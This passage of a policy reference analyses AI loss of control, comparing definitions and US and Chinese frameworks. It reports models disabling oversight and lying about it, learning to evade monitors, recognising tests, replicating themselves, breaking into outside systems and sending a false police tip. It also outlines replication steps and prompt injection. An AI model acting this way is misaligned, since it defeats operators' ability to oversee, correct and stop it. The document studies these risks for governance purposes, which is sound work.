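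Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, would make overreliance central to loss of control. They define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control. Unlike the other definitions, this one covers a society that could no longer feed itself without AI, which would be in trouble even if the AI were obedient. But it is too broad for a risk framework, because almost any serious infrastructure failure would qualify. Overreliance also calls for a different remedy, because a better off switch would not help if staff could no longer do the work without AI.

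### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself without human approval, unlike the routine copying that cloud services do when demand rises. To replicate this way, a system would have to obtain its own weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, pay for or break into that computer, install itself, and avoid removal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported in February that models could carry out some steps of autonomous replication. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o were good at obtaining computing power but less consistent at other steps, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. In a separate laboratory study, researchers presented a model with code and weights as its own, and it copied them to a new server. These results come from models that are now well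 out of date, and agents have since broken into outside companies' systems, which may be a way around the identity checks.

Replication can lead to loss of control, but either can happen without the other. A model that copied itself to a second server would have replicated, but people would have kept control if its developer found and deleted both copies within an hour. A system that locked its operators out of a power grid would have escaped control without copying itself.

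Copies matter mainly because they make it harder to regain control. If operators had a 95 percent chance of finding and deleting any given copy, a single copy would survive 5 percent of the time. With 20 copies, and the same independent chance for each, at least one would survive about 64 percent of the time, and with 100 copies, over 99 percent. A surviving copy could then replicate again. Real searches would not be independent, since investigators who found one copy might learn where to look for the rest, but regaining control would still get harder as the copies spread.

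### Four hard cases

| Case | Somani and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Schwab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its task because someone misconfigured its environment | Only if the results could be catastrophic | No | Only if people cannot reliably stop it |
| An agent obeys an outsider's hidden instruction | Only if the results could be catastrophic | No, while the outsider directs it | Yes, if it evades oversight |
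| A model hides its reasoning but does no harm | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody can afford to switch a system off | Only if it also escapes oversight and could cause a catastrophe | Only if it also operates outside anyone's control | Yes, on a literal reading |

Some breaches result from a misconfigured environment, as in the 2026 breaches that Anthropic blamed on test machines left connected to the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and an environment that gives the system access and opportunity. A misconfigured environment meets the third condition, but the propensity may be absent, so such a breach is a failure of containment and not yet a loss of control. It would become a loss of control if the operators noticed the attack and could not end it.

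In the second case, an attacker hides text in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who holds it, and here the operator has lost it to the attacker. Ordinary security measures are the natural response. But if the hidden text also included an instruction to pass it on to other agents, the attacker might soon be unable to stop the spread, and then nobody would be in control.

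The definitions differ most over whether a model that hides its reasoning counts as loss of control. Schwab and colleagues include any system that circumvents oversight, while Somani and colleagues list deception among the warning signs. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Training against such behavior can teach a model to evade the monitor. "Warning sign" is the better label, since people may still be able to stop the model at any time. The warning is serious, though, because the people judging that the model has done no harm can no longer see everything it does.

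The last case depends on money. If shutting down the AI that runs a regional power grid would cause blackouts costing $2 billion, and a fault in it costs $10 million a month, the operators could tolerate the fault for 200 months before it cost more than the shutdown. They can switch the AI off, but they have a good reason not to. If they can still correct the fault while the system runs, they depend on the AI but remain in control. If they can't, they have lost control in the practical sense that "extremely costly" seems meant to capture, even though the system has never resisted anyone.

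### Whether human oversight language already covers it

Many frameworks never mention loss of control but ask for human oversight and for ways to override or deactivate a system, as NIST's AI RMF does in MANAGE 2.4. The case for this being enough is that an organization that can always override its systems cannot, by definition, lose control of them, whatever caused the trouble. MANAGE 2.4 applies when a system departs from its intended use, and a system that resists shutdown has plainly done so. Many of the practical measures are also the same for faulty and scheming systems. For example, Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions and tools its task requires, which limits the damage either kind can do. Schwab and colleagues even map an Indian guideline that requires human approval for critical autonomous actions as one way of addressing loss of control.

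The opposing argument is that this language assumes a system that does not resist. An emergency stop on a factory machine works partly because the machine cannot interfere with it. If a system misbehaves once in 1,000 uses and its off switch independently fails once in 1,000 attempts, both happen together once in a million uses. If a misbehaving system also tries to disable the switch and succeeds half the time, both happen together once in 2,000 uses, which is 500 times as often. Testing the switch only on well-behaved systems would not reveal this difference.

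Oversight depends on someone first noticing that a system has gone wrong, which is harder when the system conceals its actions. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem, because models now regularly recognize when they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

It is uncertain how much this matters today. The evidence for deliberate resistance comes largely from laboratory settings designed to elicit it, and experts disagree about whether systems will ever be capable of escaping control. For most current products, a working off switch and someone responsible for using it are probably adequate. However, a framework that requires only these measures addresses malfunction but assumes the switch will still work if a system resists being shut down.

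A framework can add the missing part with little text. New South Wales, in an assessment framework for its own agencies, asks whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. Among 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found only four that call for testing controllability, three from New South Wales and one from India.

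### What earns a coverage level

To count as addressing loss of control, a text has to recognize that control itself might fail. Oversight language alone is not enough, so the AI RMF's shutdown provisions are rated "not named".

| Coverage level | What the text must contain for loss of control |
|---|---|
| Named | A statement that people may become unable to constrain, correct or stop an AI system |
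| Explained | An account of how, such as concealment, disabled monitoring or replication |
| Assessed | A test that gives the system a realistic opportunity to evade control |
| Controlled | A stated trigger, and a measure that works without the system's cooperation |

Using an account the system cannot reach to cut off its access to computers would satisfy the last requirement, but instructing the system to stop would not. Official terms, such as the US "SI control incident" or China's term for loss of control, are rated only on the events their definitions describe. A definition that covered only misconfigured agents would therefore not count as naming loss of control.

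Autonomous replication needs its own rating because a rule against stealing model weights does not refer to replication unless its drafters recognized that the model itself could take them.

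## Loss of control in US federal guidance, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, the White House identified AI evading human control as a danger, but it withdrew the text in January 2025. Research plans and military policy continued to use the word "control", usually in a narrower sense. In October 2026, federal agencies returned to the subject with guidance on AI agents that get past the limits their operators set.

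### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

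The word "permitting" doesn't specify whether the model or its user does the evading. A model that hid its actions from its developer would fit, but so would one that helped a trader hide losses from a supervisor. The definition also covers models whose safeguards try to stop users from exploiting their dangerous abilities, but it has no similar sentence about safeguards against the model itself. The order's opening list of harms, which includes fraud, bias, lost jobs and threats to national security, also omits loss of control.

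The order required companies building models that met this definition to report to the federal government, at first only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies also had to report the results of tests for certain dangers, including a model's ability to replicate or spread itself, but only if they had run such tests.

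Biden also told NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which became the Generative AI Profile. NIST dropped misaligned goals and deception from the final version, so its practical guidance left out loss of control, a danger the White House had named in a definition.

### The 2024 memorandum and the AI Safety Institute

In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25. The policy archive AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) summarizes it as a directive to lead in safe AI development and to use AI for national security. The memorandum directed the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST unit now called CAISSI, to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the developers agreed. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the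 building of other models with the same dangerous abilities.

That instruction went further than the order's definition because it called for an agency to investigate what a model might do without a person directing it. The institute still had to decide what counted as a malicious act and which results were cause for concern.

The institute had already reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published results for one model from each company, covering biological and cyber capabilities and skill at software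 and AI development. Skill at software and AI development bears on whether a model could help build its successors, but it doesn't show whether the model would try to evade human control.

The institute's guidance, AI 800-1, was narrower than its testing, because it dealt only with deliberate misuse.

### Revocation and renaming

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through an order titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025) and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

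The revocation removed the only federal definition that listed evasion of human control as a mark of a dangerous model, along with the reporting duty. But NIST's Generative AI Profile stayed in use, and the 2024 memorandum formally remained in place for more than 16 months, until Trump replaced it in June 2026.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its testing role, but its evaluations were now to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" had much the same effect as NIST's rule about an "existing empirical evidence base" in the Generative AI Profile. Cyber and biological risks met this standard because testers could measure them. Loss of control, for which there was little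 evidence in mid-2025 outside laboratory experiments, was not on the list.

The center was also to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and other covert malicious behavior. The administration therefore accepted that a model might secretly act against its users, but only if a rival country had built it. Testers would use many of the same techniques to look for hidden behavior in Chinese and American models, so their expertise could carry over, although this mandate covered only foreign systems.

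### What the AI Action Plan removed and kept

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. The clearest target was GOVERN 3, the category on prioritizing workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 remains the main text.

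None of the requested deletions affects how the framework treats catastrophic risk. The three subjects are unrelated to the instruction in section 1.2.3 to stop work when catastrophic risks are present, and to the shutdown mechanisms in MANAGE 2.4. The White House also did not ask NIST to add anything on weapons or loss of control, so a revision that followed the plan exactly would leave the framework's coverage of extreme risks as it was in 2023.

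Elsewhere in its AI Action Plan, the White House called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also called for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

The plan recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a program on interpretability, AI control systems and resistance to attack, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Among safety researchers, "AI control" means methods that keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. The plan justified the program on more practical grounds, that developers often cannot explain why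 a model gave a particular answer and that the armed forces cannot easily rely on a system they cannot predict. Much of the same research would serve both the military's need for dependable tools and safety researchers' concern about deceptive systems.

A passage on incident response attracted less notice but mattered more in the end. As quoted in *AI Incident Management*, slides by two NIST officials (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), it calls for planning so that "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized", and for the government to add AI to its existing incident response doctrine. The passage assumes only that AI will sometimes fail, which was easier to agree on, and does not mention systems that evade control. NIST later cited it as the basis for its guidance on agents that do evade control.

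### Control as a condition of federal contracts

Two presidential documents of June 2026 moved most federal work on dangerous models to the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and gives NIST only a consulting role.

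The order does not mention loss of control. Its designation depends on cyber ability alone, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at hiding its actions from its developer. The criminal provisions have a similar gap. They direct prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, such as a thief who sends an agent to steal data. But when an agent breaks in on its own initiative, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, prosecutors may struggle to find a person who intended the crime.

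The Congressional Research Service describes the order as continuing an "apparent shift" from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from outside attack. The strongest federal action that month is consistent with this shift. The government blocked two of Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The Congressional Research Service links the restriction to advanced cyber capabilities.

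Three days after the order, Trump signed the memorandum that replaced Biden's. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives. Controllability means people can watch a system's actions and their results, and correct it when necessary.

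That definition describes what an organization has when it has not lost control, but it does not describe how control might fail or require agencies to test whether a system would resist correction. The memorandum orders standard testing methods and research on controllability, so such tests could follow. But its definition of AI incident response covers only degraded performance and lost or leaked data, whether through malfunction or attack. If an agent that schedules supply flights began moving money between accounts without permission, the event would not fit the definition as long as the flights still ran on time and no data was lost or leaked.

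The memorandum is more specific about losing control to a supplier. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system the armed forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. This makes sense because a commander cannot plan around software that its maker might switch off during an operation. But a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a system would have to persuade the government to act instead of shutting the system down itself.

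According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST, a civilian body, for voluntary tests, while the Trump administration makes assurance a term of the contract and has the security agencies do the testing. This gives the requirement more force than anything NIST publishes. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The requirement covers only the systems these agencies adopt, so it would not apply to a laboratory testing an unreleased model on its own servers, where most of the 2026 incidents began.

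### The return through incident response

CAISI had begun work on AI agents before those incidents became public. In January 2026 it asked for comments on how to secure agents. Some of the risks it described involve an attacker, who might hide instructions in data that an agent reads or tamper with the model during training. CAISI also asked about agents that undermine security without any attacker, for example by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. NIST had cut misaligned goals from the Generative AI Profile in 2024, and CAISI's request brought them back into a federal document as a computer security issue.

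NIST then announced a May 14 workshop on AI incident management, warning of a "new class of incidents". More than 400 people took part. The workshop came two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the federal government had begun returning to the subject before that case. That summer's disclosures made the subject urgent and gave officials real events to write about.

On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI. The same day, he signed Executive Order 14434, which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

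Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but a federal document on "SI agents" is about the ordinary agents of 2026. A reader who missed this could wrongly set the document aside as guidance for the distant future. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order imposes no obligations on private parties and changes no statute. The order does require Trump's science adviser to propose a new legal definition by late November 2026. If Congress adopted a new definition, that could change which products fall under federal laws that refer to AI.

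### The October 2026 Key Practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It defines an "SI control incident" as an incident in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only measures that the operator imposed to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight.

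According to a lawyer's summary in National Law Review, whose lead author belongs to a NIST advisory consortium, the computer system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. The agencies also count some events outside computing as control incidents, such as operating physical equipment without authorization, contacting outsiders or making unauthorized payments. The false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police would count as one.

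An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the act as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. The category therefore focuses on agents that depart from their task on their own. This definition is hard to apply during an incident because investigators may not know whether a hidden instruction was involved. Participants in NIST's workshop noted that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents difficult to reproduce.

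The breaches that Anthropic attributed to a wrongly connected test environment are hard to classify. The models were carrying out a hacking exercise, but nobody had told them to attack real companies. The agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, which suggests that an event can still count as loss of control when an operator's mistake contributed to it.

The definition of a control incident doesn't require a minimum level of harm or any difficulty regaining control. An agent that left its permitted area could cause a control incident even if engineers stopped it a minute later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more narrowly, requiring that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. A control incident is therefore better understood as a possible step toward loss of control. The agencies also define a "near-miss"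 as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident but did not become one.

The ten practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | Number of practices | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | Limit what agents can reach, and get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 2 | Watch for unexpected activity, and protect the monitors from the agents |
| Respond | 2 | Preserve evidence, and shut the activity down |
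| Recover | 1 | Confirm that containment works before agents restart |
| Report | 3 | Tell affected parties and the government, and share lessons publicly |

The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, had in mind "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems that are not public. The practices therefore cover work inside the laboratory, which MEASURE 2.6 of the AI RMF leaves out.

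The agencies also no longer assume that an AI system will cooperate with its controls. They tell operators to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also tell operators to keep agents away from monitoring tools and logs, and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on whatever is monitoring the agent. After an incident during training, operators are to avoid any correction that would make later misbehavior harder to detect. This last instruction reflects the laboratory finding that training against bad behavior can teach a model to hide it.

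NIST describes the practices as voluntary. They share a weakness with the AI RMF, because an organization's own senior leaders decide whether the risk is acceptable for work to start or resume. The agencies suggest bringing in independent auditors and evaluators, but an auditor's doubts would not stop a run that the leaders wanted to continue. The agencies also ask companies to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. If companies do so, their reports could supply the count of blocked attempts that public disclosures leave out. By contrast, a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

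### The organizations that agents broke into

The TechRadar opinion article, whose author co-founded a security company, argues that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and left out their victims. None of the outside organizations that agents reached in 2026 was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the main audience. The article also objects that the agencies' list of what to monitor omits the accounts and access credentials an agent uses to act inside someone else's systems. A laboratory following the practices would cancel the credentials it controls, but the victim would have to find and cancel its own.

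Delays make this worse because companies typically keep the relevant records for 90 days, according to the article. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, which would leave investigators six days to save the earliest entries. Google took about four months to confirm the breach of three companies in May, and a company with a 90-day policy would have deleted the earliest entries by then.

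The criticism is partly unfair. The agencies ask laboratories to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems were only a route to another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with incident responders at the affected organizations. They also say the practices may apply to companies that deploy agents, and ExecutiveGov reports that later phases of the work may address agentic AI more broadly. But a victim benefits only if the laboratory detects the incident, chooses to follow voluntary guidance and acts before the records disappear. The practices include little guidance for a victim that detects the problem itself, such as a hospital that notices a strange login.

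### NIST's plan for broader guidance

In early November 2026, NIST reported on the May workshop in Internal Report 8621. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants said that ordinary security monitoring may miss a change in a model's behavior or an agent's unauthorized action, and that disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent with access to many tools and connected services.

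According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on responding to computer security incidents. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that could cause harm. NIST also plans to revisit its guidance on keeping logs and set up a group where organizations can share lessons from incidents.

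Part B matters more for loss of control because it would extend the subject beyond frontier laboratories to guidance for any organization that handles security incidents. It is also the less certain of the two, and NIST has set no deadlines. Its categories need care as well, because if Part B treated an agent that evades its monitors as an ordinary malfunction, an organization might restart the system and investigate no further.

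NIST quotes a warning that urgency is needed because automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A response plan that waits for a human decision at every step could therefore fail even if everyone follows it.

### Coverage in the federal texts

| Text | Loss of control | Autonomous replication | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Named | Named | A phrase in a definition, and a duty to report any test results on self-replication |
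| AI Action Plan (2025) | Not named | Not named | Research on AI control, with no account of control failing |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Not named | Not named | Cyber capability only |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Not named | Not named | Requires controllable systems but does not consider resistance |
| Key Practices (2026) | Controlled, on a generous reading | Explained | Shutdown after unintended activity, and a check of containment before restart |

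The Key Practices reach the highest level for loss of control because under them operators test their controls with both people and AI systems, shut agents down when controls fail or someone tampers with a monitor, and restart them only after checking containment. Restricting an agent's network access works whether or not the agent cooperates. The rating is generous because the agencies let each organization judge how much risk is acceptable. The agencies identify copying model weights and running unmonitored copies as particular replication concerns, but the tests apply to controls in general, so a developer could pass them without learning whether its model can replicate.

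### CAISSI without a permanent leader

By November 2026, CAISI, the agency that would receive the voluntary reports, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. One director, Collin Burns, left in April within days of his appointment. NDTV cites reports that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without a public explanation. The head of NIST now also runs the center.

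CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In August, members of Congress asked why it had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely AI systems performed. It still helped write the Key Practices two months later, so the halt affects test results more than guidance. Test results are harder to replace, because companies can write their own procedures but few outsiders can test an unreleased model. Sayash Kapoor, a skeptic about catastrophic risk, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

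Two anonymous former officials said CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects more broadly to treating model safety as a national security matter, which he thinks encourages secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

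The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks.

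## China's AI Safety Governance Framework on loss of control

The first version of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework included loss of control, two months after NIST left it out of its July 2024 Generative AI Profile. The framework comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. TC260 released version 1.0 on September 9, 2024, version 2.0 on September 15, 2025, and version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, each during the country's annual cybersecurity week.

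### Authors and legal weight

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which guided all three versions of the framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. For version 2.0, China's computer emergency response center brought together research institutes, universities and companies, and the acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, TC260 convened the contributors, including the CAC's data and technology center, according to the state news agency Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

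The framework has no legal force. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens version 1.0 to a toolbox. Sheehan and Singer put version 2.0 in the same class as NIST's AI RMF, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 was released, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labeling AI-generated content, were in effect by October. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

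### One sentence in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists 26 risks. The last, filed under ethical risks, is AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". In one sentence, TC260 warns that AI may acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek "external power" and try to take control from humans. Neither self-replication nor the pursuit of power appears in the AI RMF.

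Self-awareness does not fit well in that list. A system could copy itself and resist shutdown without being aware of anything, and developers have no accepted test for whether a model is self-aware. Including it makes the other items, which engineers can test for, seem more remote than they are.

*AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", but the countermeasures are less substantial. A table at the end matches each risk with technical measures. The only one for uncontrollable AI is that systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. This measure would probably not apply if a company's unreleased model copied itself to a rented server, because the model would not yet be in use in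 a key sector. TC260 also calls for registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", but it gives no figure.

TC260 gives weapons more attention, warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It asks developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training, and asks for better tracing of how AI systems are used. The table pairs the weapons risk with tracing and with limits on features that people might abuse, but it lists the data measure under improper training content and data leakage, where someone looking up weapons would not find it. The entry on cyberattacks has a bigger problem, because its only technical measure protects the model itself from tampering and would not help a hospital that an attacker targeted using the model.

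### What most of the list is about

A small share of the 26 risks in version 1.0 concern extreme harm. The subject categories below are this reference's own, and a few risks could fit in more than one.

| Subject | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Faults and weaknesses in AI systems and their supply chain | 8 | Backdoors, interrupted chip supplies |
| Content and public opinion | 6 | False output, "cognitive warfare" |
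| Data handling | 4 | Illegal collection, leaks |
| Crime, cyberattacks and weapons | 3 | Teaching criminal techniques |
| Bias and discrimination | 2 | Prejudice in training data |
| Economic and social order | 2 | Changing views on jobs and childbearing |
| AI escaping human control | 1 | Self-replication |

Content, data, bias and social order account for 14 of the 26 risks. Bias and data also dominate the AI RMF, but it has no comparable focus on public opinion. TC260 warns that AI-generated content could threaten "ideological security" and that social media bots could shape what people believe. According to Sheehan and Singer, the Communist Party kept its focus on such content in version 2.0, which covers nearly thirty risks, and the need to control politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

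### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 added "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" to the four principles in version 1.0. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) summarizes his view that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. An appendix on trustworthy AI turns the principle into a design rule that people keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system.

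TC260 now writes that AI may go through "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" before it gathers resources, replicates itself and competes with people for control. If so, tests of today's models may be of little use for predicting how next year's will behave. TC260 also moved this scenario into a new category, derivative risks, which covers the wider effects of AI on society, including job losses, electricity use and emotional dependence on chatbots.

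TC260 proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for this danger in "extreme situations". The summary by Sheehan and Singer does not define an extreme situation. One-click control, like the shutdown mechanisms in the AI RMF, fails once a developer has published a model's weights, as Chinese developers often do. Version 2.0 is the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of models with published weights, including the risk that criminals could turn them into "malicious models". Its technical remedy, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying, is to better assess how security flaws spread from one model to another.

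TC260 describes how AI could contribute to weapons risks in more detail than before. Models train on broad collections of text that include the basic theory behind nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The list omits radiological weapons. Terrorists could combine this knowledge with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, and existing arms controls could fail. The main technical countermeasure is still to keep sensitive data out of training, worded almost as it was in version 1.0. At best, this addresses training but not retrieval, because a model can look up documents that were never in its training data. TC260 also calls for stricter control over what people use AI for in these fields.

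The committee also introduced a grading system. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists five levels from "low" to "extremely serious". The grade depends on where people use the AI, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Because two of these factors concern use, a very capable model that only its developer has run could get a lower grade than its abilities suggest.

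The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control as only a future danger. The committee writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of its development will escape human prediction and control. Unlike the earlier scenario, this concern does not depend on AI becoming self-aware. Version 3.0 keeps the principle on preventing loss of control and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

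### The Chinese word for loss of control

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), an everyday word for anything that slips out of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security studies center CISS, found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing. It proposes that loss of control occurs when an AI system fails to work toward the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The second condition is close to the meaning used in this reference. The first would include an ordinary malfunction, such as a translation program that keeps producing poems.

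TC260 and other Chinese bodies use the idea in at least four ways.

| Where it appears | What is out of control | Closest term here |
|---|---|---|
| Principle added in version 2.0 | An AI system that threatens human survival and development | Loss of control |
| Weapons passage in version 2.0 | Knowledge of how to make weapons | CBRN misuse |
| Version 1.0, on finance, energy and traffic | A system that breaks down through improper use or attack | Malfunction or cyberattack |
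| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | An agent's actions while it is running | Possible step toward loss of control |

The weapons passage is about the state losing control over dangerous knowledge. The AI in it does what its user asks, so the passage is not a warning about AI escaping its makers. The passage that does describe an escape has a heading that uses a phrase meaning "to break away from human control" instead of the usual term, *shikong*, so a search for *shikong* could miss the most relevant heading in the document.

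Little of the language on loss of control concerns social disorder. TC260 covers threats to the "traditional social order" under a separate heading. The closest overlap is the passage about finance, energy and traffic, where system failures endanger "socioeconomic security and stability".

Translation changes the strength of some claims. In the English text of version 1.0, TC260 writes that "there is a risk" of AI seizing control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports the same sentence more cautiously, as saying that this could not be ruled out. In the Chinese text of the new principle, TC260 vows to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity, but the English has the vaguer phrase "uncontrolled risks". Tsinghua CISS's English text of one measure says developers "will be required" to test regularly for a potential risk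 of loss of control, but its Chinese text contains no word for a requirement.

### Coverage levels

| Risk | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Explained, on a generous reading | Explained |
| Autonomous replication | Named | Named |
| CBRN misuse | Explained | Explained |

Version 1.0 gets the generous rating for loss of control because its single sentence lists steps, including replication, by which AI could escape. The regular tests in version 2.0 could arguably raise the rating to "assessed", but that level requires giving the system a realistic opportunity to evade control, and the framework calls for testing only in general terms. The circuit breakers cannot earn "controlled" because that rating requires reaching "assessed" first. Both versions list replication without explaining how a model would manage it. On weapons, TC260 identifies the likely attackers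 and how AI would help them, but it describes no test of whether a given model would do so.

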